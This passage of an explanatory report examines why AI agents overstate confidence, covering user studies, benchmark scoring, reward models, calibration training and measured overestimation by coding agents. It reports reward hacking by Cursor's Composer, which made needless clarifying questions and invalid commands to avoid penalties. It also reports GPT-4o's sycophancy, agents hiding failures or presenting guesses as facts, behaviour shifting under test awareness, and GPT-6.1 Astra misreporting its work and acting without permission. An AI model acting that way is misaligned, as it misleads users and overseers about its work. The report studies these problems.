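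People also overestimate how often language models are right. UC Irvine (2025) reports this finding from research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, and adds that uncertain phrasing can help users judge accuracy better. *Have you ever noticed that ChatGPT speaks like a know-it-all?*, a short summary of research on the same problem, reports that the models' internal values accurately reflected the uncertainty of their answers, but their text sounded more confident. Prompting the models to express suitable uncertainty narrowed the gap considerably. Because the information about uncertainty was already available, a vendor could have helped users judge the answers better without improving the model's own judgment.

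### Reliance follows the wording

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, isolated the effect of wording. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and tested them in that language and in English. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening was strongly worded, participants relied on the answer 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

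The researchers then multiplied these rates by how often a model's strongly worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 11% of these answers were wrong in English and 15% in Japanese. The estimated chance that a user would rely on a wrong, strongly worded answer was about 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but this didn't protect users, because the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English.

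A reliance rate of 66% is not excessive in itself, because the researchers found that 89% of GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were correct, although they measured this on a different set of questions. The harm comes from the 11% that were wrong but sounded just as sure. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but the participants' response to wording doesn't depend on the model.

Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely more on plain answers that don't mention confidence, such as "The answer is...", than on answers that stress their certainty. A vendor can therefore gain from false confidence without training its agent to claim certainty.

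### Users rate confident answers as more useful

An experiment in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) measured both how useful people found an AI and how much they relied on it. The 184 participants first answered each of 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. They also rated the AI's usefulness on each puzzle from 1 to 4. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people in a pilot study solved about 26% unaided.

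On eight puzzles, the AI's answers were labeled high confidence when they were right and low confidence when they were wrong. On seven the labels were reversed, and on five they were medium. Seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels were correct and by only 2 points when they were reversed.

The table shows how participants responded to each label. The last two columns are odds-based measures of two mistakes, and a higher number means the mistake was more common.

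| Confidence label | Mean usefulness rating | Giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | Keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.48 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 2.24 | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 1.87 | 0.14 | 5.96 |

Participants did notice calibration, rating the AI 2.21 on average when its labels fit and 2.09 when they were reversed. But this 0.12-point difference is only about a fifth of the 0.61-point difference between high and low confidence.

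An overconfident agent would label nearly every answer "high" rather than reverse its labels. In this experiment, answers labeled "high" had an average rating of 2.48 even though some of them were wrong, compared with 2.21 for answers with fitting labels. If those ratings held for an AI that was always sure, it would get better reviews than a calibrated one while leading its users to make more errors. They might not hold, because people who see "high" on every answer may learn to ignore it. Fregosi and colleagues also used one fixed order and gave each puzzle the same label for every participant, so differences between the puzzles could account for part of the results.

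### Users can like an honest AI and rely on it less

Stated uncertainty can also raise an AI's ratings. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) had 240 participants predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. They compared AI predictions that stated no uncertainty with ones that disclosed uncertainty from either randomness in the data or limits to what the model had learned. Both kinds of disclosure modestly increased satisfaction and perceived usefulness, even though they reduced reliance on the AI. Disclosing randomness reduced reliance more.

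This finding need not conflict with the low usefulness ratings for low-confidence answers in the puzzle experiment, because the two experiments make different comparisons. Fregosi and colleagues compared answers from one AI that always disclosed its confidence, whereas Asrzad and colleagues compared disclosing confidence with not disclosing it. A user can be disappointed by a low confidence score on one answer and still prefer an AI that gives scores.

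Disclosure could therefore hurt a vendor that charges by the task but help one that sells subscriptions, if satisfied users are more likely to renew. Expressing moderate doubt may even increase trust. Rathi and colleagues cite Xu, Song and Lee (2025), who found that users trusted a language model more when it expressed medium uncertainty.

Overstatement can sometimes also help the user. Fregosi and colleagues discuss an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) in which an AI that appeared more confident than it was could improve people's accuracy, because people interpret probabilities poorly. Suppose a user takes 15 points off every probability an agent states, and should delegate whenever the chance of success is above 75%. They will read an honest 85% as 70% and needlessly do the task themselves. If the agent said 100%, they would read it as 85% and correctly delegate.

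But the right amount of inflation differs from user to user, and someone who takes the 100% literally will skip checks they should make. A vendor paid by the task would also earn more by inflating the score beyond what helps the user. Once users discover the inflation, they will discount the agent's reports further. To correct for misreading, a vendor could instead show users how often the agent had succeeded on past tasks with the same score.

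### Few studies observe a purchase

In these experiments, participants paid for advice only when the advisers were human. The experiments on AI measured what participants thought of an answer or did with it, mostly in a single session, so they are weak evidence of whether a customer would renew a subscription after six months of errors. Short experiments probably exaggerate the reward for sounding sure when errors are easy to see, since Sah and colleagues found that five visible mistakes were enough to make confidence a disadvantage. Longer use may not reduce the reward if errors stay hidden.

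Companies also buy differently from individuals, because the manager who signs the contract may never use the agent and may judge it by a demonstration, a trial or complaints from staff. Business surveys on trust in agents record opinions, which can't replace data on what companies buy.

Most of the tasks were also single questions with a right answer. They didn't test how users respond when an agent stops halfway through a job to ask for help, so they can't show whether people would pay more for one that interrupts less. A vendor could find out by randomly assigning new customers to two versions of the same agent, one that asks for help when it should and one that asks less often. It would need to compare renewals as well as satisfaction, and check a sample of the finished work for errors the customers missed.

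## How do benchmarks and training pass that reward on to the agent?

Buyers' preference for confidence can shape an AI model even if nobody at the vendor intends it to. Developers compare versions of a model by benchmark scores, train models on human preferences, and adjust them in response to feedback from live products. If any of these methods favors a confident answer over an honest "I'm not sure," the finished agent may do the same.

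### Why guessing pays on most benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that most benchmarks reward guessing. The article first appeared as a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

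On a typical benchmark, a right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A model with a chance p of being right therefore scores p points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so guessing raises its expected score however small p is. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 times, scores higher on average than abstaining.

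The same holds for agents. Suppose a benchmark includes the task of helping the customer who wants a refund for "the blue jacket" when the order contains two. If only a correct refund earns a point, an agent that picks a jacket at random scores half a point on average, while an agent that stops to ask scores zero.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row of the table shows the scores recalculated with a three-point penalty for each wrong answer.

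| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Average score without a penalty | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Average score with a penalty of 3 | −0.46 | −2.10 |

Ranking by accuracy alone puts o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would reverse the ranking. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain GPT-5-mini's lower rank.

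### How large the penalty should be

Let a wrong answer cost L points. Answering now earns p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is more than the zero points for abstaining when

p > L/(1 + L).

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t).

For a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points by answering. At 60%, it loses an average of 0.60 points, so it should abstain. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for a threshold of 0.9.

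The penalty of 3 matches the earlier example, in which a question costs the user $5 and an error costs $20. Compared with asking, a correct action saves $5 and a wrong one costs an extra $15, three times as much. The escalation threshold is 0.75 in both cases, so a benchmark with this penalty would reward an agent for asking exactly when its user would want it to.

### Nine of ten benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining

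Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks drawn from four leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The exception was WildBench, where another model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even so, an admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4 on WildBench because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer containing made-up facts could score 5 or 6.

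Of the nine benchmarks, SWE-bench is the most relevant to agents. It tests them on 2,294 real programming problems and scores them by how many they solve with their code changes. Agents get no credit for a faulty change or for warning that they aren't sure how to fix a problem.

The ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some less prominent benchmarks credit uncertainty. HiL-Bench, for example, scores the questions that agents ask. But Kalai and colleagues argue that extra tests have little influence while the main leaderboards still reward guessing, because developers use the main scores to choose training data, model designs and algorithms. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), describes accuracy-only scoreboards as "motivating developers to build models that guess rather than hold back."

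Three of the article's four authors have worked for OpenAI, so they have seen how a leading developer uses benchmarks, but OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmarks instead of its own choices. The researchers prove that guessing raises scores, but they don't measure how much this has changed any model. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its frequent abstentions lowered its accuracy score, which suggests that developers can resist the pressure.

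### Telling the model what an error costs

Test designers have long subtracted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks also state the penalty in each question, an approach they call an "open rubric." A model can then guess freely when there is no penalty and abstain more often when the penalty is large. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking depends partly on which model's usual tendency to guess suits it.

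To test the proposal, the researchers added a simple safeguard to four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table compares ordinary accuracy with the score when the question stated a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with stated penalty | Same score with safeguard |
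|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers from every model, yet a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for all four models. With the stated penalty, it improved every score. The researchers also tried penalties of 3 and 9, under which all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty therefore didn't make them cautious enough.

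Real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model that does well with open rubrics may still guess too often in ordinary use. The scoring also covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it would need an extra rule to credit an agent for asking a good question and then finishing the job.

### Reward models prefer direct answers, even wrong ones

Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then use its scores to train the main model, making high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. If people find confident answers more useful, as in the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, a reward model can learn to give answers higher scores for sounding confident.

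Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for this bias in five openly available reward models, including the one at the top of a public ranking. They worded answers either directly ("The answer is...") or with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think..."). A good reward model should score a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

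All five reward models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, although one model was an exception on one dataset. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, the models' accuracy at picking the right one fell by 22.6% on average. Leng and colleagues had reported a bias against uncertainty in 2025, and these results show that it persists in newer reward models.

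A model trained with such scores can score higher on almost any question by dropping the hedge, without improving its answers. But Fein and colleagues did not test whether models trained this way pick up the bias. They also used fairly small reward models and questions with known answers, and commercial developers may have better reward models.

The researchers greatly reduced the penalty for hedging without lowering the reward models' average accuracy, which stayed at 70.1% on a general test. They did this by finding a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged from direct answers, then removing it. Afterward, the models still gave higher scores to direct wording on questions they could judge correctly, but gave higher scores to hedged wording on those they got wrong.

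### What live feedback did to GPT-4o

Developers can also train on the reactions of paying customers. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The change made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more flattering. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

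User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive user data. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

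The OpenAI episode shows that customers' ratings can push a model toward behavior that its developer's guidelines discourage. In this case the behavior was flattery, and OpenAI did not report that the update made the model state higher confidence. If users also give more thumbs-up to confident answers, the same process could make a model overconfident.

### When live feedback made an agent ask too much

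Customer feedback can also push an agent toward caution. Cursor, which sells programming software, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by writing no code. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

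In an earlier version of the training, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its score. If this description is right, something in the model distinguished hard tasks from easy ones, but the reward led it to use that information to avoid penalties rather than to warn the user.

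According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of industry case studies, Cursor also trained its code-completion model, Tab, by rewarding it for showing a suggestion only when the user was likely enough to accept it. Tab then made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose by 28%. Unwanted suggestions interrupt programmers, so in this case making fewer of them improved the product.

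Live feedback works best against errors that users notice quickly. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that appears a month later may never affect the reward. Vendors may also notice sooner when an agent asks too many questions than when it asks too few. Composer's rate of editing fell when it asked too many, but the rate might have risen if it had asked too few, which could easily look like progress.

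### Rewarding accurate confidence

Many reasoning models are trained with the same scoring that benchmarks use, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This encourages guessing, but it doesn't directly encourage stating high confidence, because a model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.6 whether it states 60% or 100% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, attach a cost to it. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

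c − (q − c)².

The subtracted part is the Brier score, a standard measure of a forecast's error. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when q equals p. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A reward based on the Brier score alone would not encourage this, because the model could get the best possible score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

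Damani and colleagues trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. The table compares RLCR with the untrained model and with training for accuracy alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

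| Training | Accuracy on trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the trained task but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. In a separate mathematics experiment, calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with accuracy-only training, while accuracy was almost the same. Prompting the accuracy-trained model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less, reducing its calibration error on the paragraph questions from 0.37 to 0.34.

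*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, MIT EECS's account of the research, describes ordinary training as making calibration worse. It did on the other tests, but on the trained task calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the answers improved. Even there, the model's confidence had become useless for separating right answers from wrong ones, doing no better than chance. Its 63% accuracy and 0.37 error imply that it reported almost 100% confidence in nearly every answer.

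### Developers can choose which way a model leans

The calibration reward is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. If each question has a random confidence threshold, with suitable odds that make low thresholds more common than high ones, and the model's answer counts only when its stated confidence is above the threshold, then the average score is exactly the RLCR reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove this connection for a family of rewards in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A benchmark with stated penalties and a training run with calibration rewards can therefore encourage the same behavior.

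Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. All of them reward accurate confidence most, but a model that has trouble learning the exact figure will tend to err in the direction that is punished less. The models in their experiments generally did so, as the theory predicted. A developer could use such a reward to make an agent err on the side of asking or on the side of acting.

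It is unclear whether commercial developers use calibration rewards. Damani and colleagues report no commercial use, and their model is far smaller than leading commercial ones. Researchers are still refining the approach, and a later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also builds on the Brier score. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstains much more often than o4-mini, so a commercial developer can reduce guessing, but OpenAI does not attribute the change to calibration rewards.

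The method also has limits for agents. It needs training tasks with answers a computer can check, and the experiments used single questions rather than long jobs. Accurate figures help users only if the product shows or acts on them. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) points out that even a perfectly calibrated model can mislead users if it words every answer as "The answer is X."

### None of this requires a motive

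DeVilling argues that training on human preferences makes models indifferent to the truth rather than deceptive, because the reward depends on how an answer comes across. The argument is philosophical and adds no new data, but it fits the evidence on reward models. A developer could produce an overconfident agent by using standard benchmarks and a standard reward model, without discussing confidence or revenue.

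These mechanisms therefore don't show that any vendor chose overconfidence for profit. The GPT-4o release comes closest, because OpenAI put users' approval ahead of its testers' doubts. But the model's fault was flattery, and OpenAI called the release a mistake and began to reverse it within days. Internal records would be stronger evidence if they showed that a vendor had measured its agent's overconfidence, had a workable remedy, and rejected it because customers might use the agent less. A vendor's failure to adopt calibration rewards is much weaker evidence, because the vendor may doubt that a method tested on a small model would work on its own model.

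## How far do current agents overestimate their own work?

On hard programming tasks, agents running on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic overestimated their success rates by 34 to 55 percentage points. On easier tasks, five of six models underestimated theirs. Both results concern models that have since been replaced, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For models from mid and late 2026, most of the evidence is about agents falsely reporting that they had finished their work, and it comes largely from the developers' own tests.

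### One hundred hard programming tasks

Kaddour and colleagues took 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems that require changing an average of 107 lines across four files. For each task, one agent wrote a solution, and separate agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success. Some estimated it before the work began, from the task and the existing code. Others assessed the finished solution, either by checking whether it was correct or looking for bugs. The table compares their average estimates with the actual success rates.

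| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate before the work | Estimate after checking the solution | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. This asymmetry largely reflects the agents' high average estimates. An agent that answered 73% every time would be above 70% on every failed task and never below 30% on a successful one, and the real agents came fairly close to that.

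Seeing the solution did not help the agents tell good work from bad. Claude gave a success a higher score than a failure 64% of the time before the work and 55% afterward. The other two models also did slightly worse afterward, although differences this small could be due to chance. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success was 45% before the work, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting that the agent had no way to look up. The estimate rose to 82% once there was plausible code to read, but the solution failed.

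The agents that made these estimates could read the code but not run it. In normal use an agent can often run tests, so its estimates may be more accurate than these.

### Doubts that don't predict failure

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates of success while the work was under way. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its actual success rate of 27%. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

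Confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Claude's dropped by 46 points on successes and by 38 on failures. An agent that stopped to ask for help whenever its confidence fell would therefore have interrupted its user on good and bad runs alike. Gemini was a partial exception, since its estimates separated successes from failures somewhat better from the halfway point onward, but this result is based on only 22 successes.

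### Asking for bugs instead of approval

When agents were told to look for bugs, the share of failed tasks to which they gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. One failed solution added a single line so that a library catalog's search would return a new identifier. An agent that checked whether the line was correct gave the solution an 85% chance. An agent that looked for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still drop the identifier, and gave it a 25% chance. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

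Asking GPT to look for bugs lowered its estimates by about the same amount on successes (11 points) and failures (12 points). This cut calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, while simple rescaling against known results cut it to 0.01. A vendor with records of past tasks could therefore remove most of this average overconfidence without changing the model, but the estimates would still separate successes from failures just as poorly. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell further on failures than on successes, which suggests that the search found real faults, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

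A second opinion from another company's model would have been a poor safeguard. For 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the agents looked for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

### On easier tasks, most models were too modest

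In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate their chance of solving each of 93 easier programming tasks before attempting it, then used the estimates in a simulated market. A model earned money only if it succeeded and paid a $2 penalty if it failed. For each task, the researchers calculated the lowest price at which the model would expect to break even, and the model won the job if that price was below a random limit between $0 and $1.

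| Model | Mean stated chance | Actual success rate | Overconfidence (points) | Jobs won | Profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | +12.3 | 84.6% | $0.303 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | −1.6 | 29.3% | $0.064 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | −4.1 | 28.2% | $0.080 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | −13.3 | 5.3% | $0.007 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | −13.9 | 21.6% | $0.050 |
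| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | −17.4 | 5.4% | $0.006 |

GPT-5.2 solved as many tasks as Gemini but earned a fiftieth as much, because its lower estimates of its own chance of success made its prices too high to win much work. Ignoring computing costs, a model with a chance p of success breaks even at a price of $2 × (1 − p)/p. That price is $0.15 at Gemini's average estimate and $1.16 at GPT-5.2's, which is above the highest possible price limit.

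Gemini's overconfidence was profitable because the tasks were easy. If its jobs had been as hard as those in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, where it succeeded 22% of the time, it would have earned an average of $0.22 per job and paid an average of $1.56 in penalties, even at the maximum price of $1. Few real contracts contain such a penalty, so overconfidence might still be profitable on hard tasks outside the simulation.

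The two experiments suggest that agents' stated confidence barely changes with task difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 27% of the hard tasks and 81% of the easier ones, but its average estimate before the work rose only from 64% to 77%. Gemini's average estimate fell from 99% on the hard tasks to 93% on the easier ones. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different prompts. Fradkin and Krishnan also asked agents about success in a single attempt but took the actual results from runs in which agents could test and revise their code, so the estimates may look more modest than they were.

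All six models underestimated the effort a task would take. Gemini predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens, the units of text by which developers usually charge, but used about 56,000. Giving the models a summary of their results on other tasks reduced the calibration error of their success estimates from 0.107 to 0.062. It hardly changed their profits, because they still could not predict which tasks they would solve.

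### When models act and when they escalate

A model's actions also show its confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict, from real records, whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

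The researchers gave each model a hint about how reliable a simple rule was, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They varied the reliability and estimated each model's escalation threshold, the level at which it escalated half the time. When an error is four times as bad as a question, the best threshold is 75%, but the models' thresholds ranged from 53% to more than 100%.

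| Model family | Acts more readily | Escalates more readily |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini: 53% | GPT-5-nano: 91% |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5-9B: 56% | Qwen3.5-397B: 81% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B: 85% | Mixtral 8x7B: above 100% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick: 92% | Llama 3.3 70B: above 100% |

A threshold above 100% is an extrapolation. It means the model would probably escalate more than half of its decisions even if the hint were perfectly reliable.

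The researchers then removed the hint. If a model escalated as often as it had with a 90% hint, they inferred that it was acting as if it were 90% accurate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. The accuracy implied by their behavior averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while their real accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

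Four of the models were overconfident in at least three-quarters of conditions, but Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most. On average, GPT-5-mini behaved as though it were 80% accurate and was 78% accurate, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

Developers can correct an agent's threshold for acting more easily than its estimate of its chance of being right. When an error was penalized four times as heavily as escalating, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between the two options, acting and escalating, 65% of the time. That rose to 87% when the prompt stated the penalties and the model had more time to reason. Further training on worked examples of how to weigh the penalties raised Qwen3.5-9B from 62% to nearly 100%, even on a kind of decision it had not seen in training. But the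 trained model took its chance of being right from a hint it was given. Without a hint, it made up a figure, usually an optimistic 75% to 85%, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time under the same penalties.

The models made single yes-or-no predictions, and most were small or already dated, so their thresholds may not match those of agents on sale now. Still, the results show that a customer can't tell from a model's name how readily an agent will ask.

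### Research and data analysis

An agent can give modest confidence figures and still reach conclusions that its evidence doesn't support. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on GPT-5.2-Codex with one yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets. The researchers repeated each analysis 100 times with changes that shouldn't matter to a competent analyst, such as extra columns of irrelevant data. For six datasets, the repeated runs didn't solidly support a "yes," although a single run could produce one for any of the 11. The agent sometimes found a strong relationship even after the researchers shuffled the data to destroy every real pattern. In some of these cases, it had tried several statistical tests and relied on the most favorable.

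A second agent then reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 slightly different versions would give a more positive answer. Its estimates tracked the real figures only weakly, with a correlation of 0.34 on the original data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70, so the agent was vague rather than overconfident. A user would see a firm conclusion in the report and learn very little by asking how stable it was.

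The evidence on agents doing scientific research is thinner. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5 five AI research problems from recent papers, with the papers' solutions removed. The agent improved on the existing methods in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The paper lists overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the agent's recurring faults, alongside impatience and poor use of time. That finding describes how the agent chose which ideas to pursue and doesn't compare its stated confidence with its results.

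### False reports from newer models

Anthropic's system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of each major model it releases, include a test of whether a model admits to failures. The model must summarize a transcript of programming work containing problems that a user would probably miss, such as failed tests or missing features. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model failed to disclose the problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Digital Applied (2026), citing the card for Claude Fable 5, gives rates of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 on what appears to be the same test.

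The transcript contains the evidence of failure, as did the logs that Smyth and colleagues used, so this test depends more on reporting that evidence than on judging difficult work. One developer's models ranged from 3.7% to 65.2%, a wider gap than any difference in calibration between the companies' models in the programming experiments.

Low rates on a scripted test don't guarantee accurate reports in daily work. Anthropic's June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026) also covers 886 sessions in which company staff used Mythos 5. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an analysis of the card, the model's recurring faults included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model was unsure of an answer but gave it confidently,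 which is overstatement in the strict sense.

A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found this recognition influenced a choice in 43% of its automated behavior tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5, but gave little indication of how it changed the model's behavior. The figure covers the behavior tests in general, so it's uncertain how far it applies to the summary test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

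Newer models can also be too cautious. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to the company's newest model, includes advice for developers whose agents stop before finishing their work, and "caution that builds up" is one of the behaviors it covers.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a 2026 model that got worse at both reporting and asking. The trend had been favorable earlier that year. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, OpenAI reported that the model stayed within its authorized scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks.

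On September 28, Reuters, drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, said that OpenAI was scrapping the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two ways: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools that might be unsafe (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

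The same model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, so a more capable agent doesn't necessarily report more honestly or ask when it should. A customer who tried it briefly might have noticed mainly the improvement, since it would have finished more work with fewer interruptions. By holding the model back, OpenAI gave up or at least postponed the revenue from it. That decision counts against the idea that vendors will ship any agent that looks more autonomous, although a company that expects a scandal also has a commercial reason to delay a release.

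### Is self-assessment just hard?

The difficulty of judging one's own work explains much of the measured overconfidence more simply than revenue does. The agents' estimates hardly distinguished success from failure and barely changed with the difficulty of the tasks. They also depended heavily on what the model saw. Claude's estimates averaged 17% near the end of the work and 61% when it assessed the finished code. A fixed tendency to sound confident would not produce that difference. People also find such judgments hard. When 29 human teams analyzed one of the datasets that Rewolinski and colleagues used, their conclusions varied more than the agent's did.

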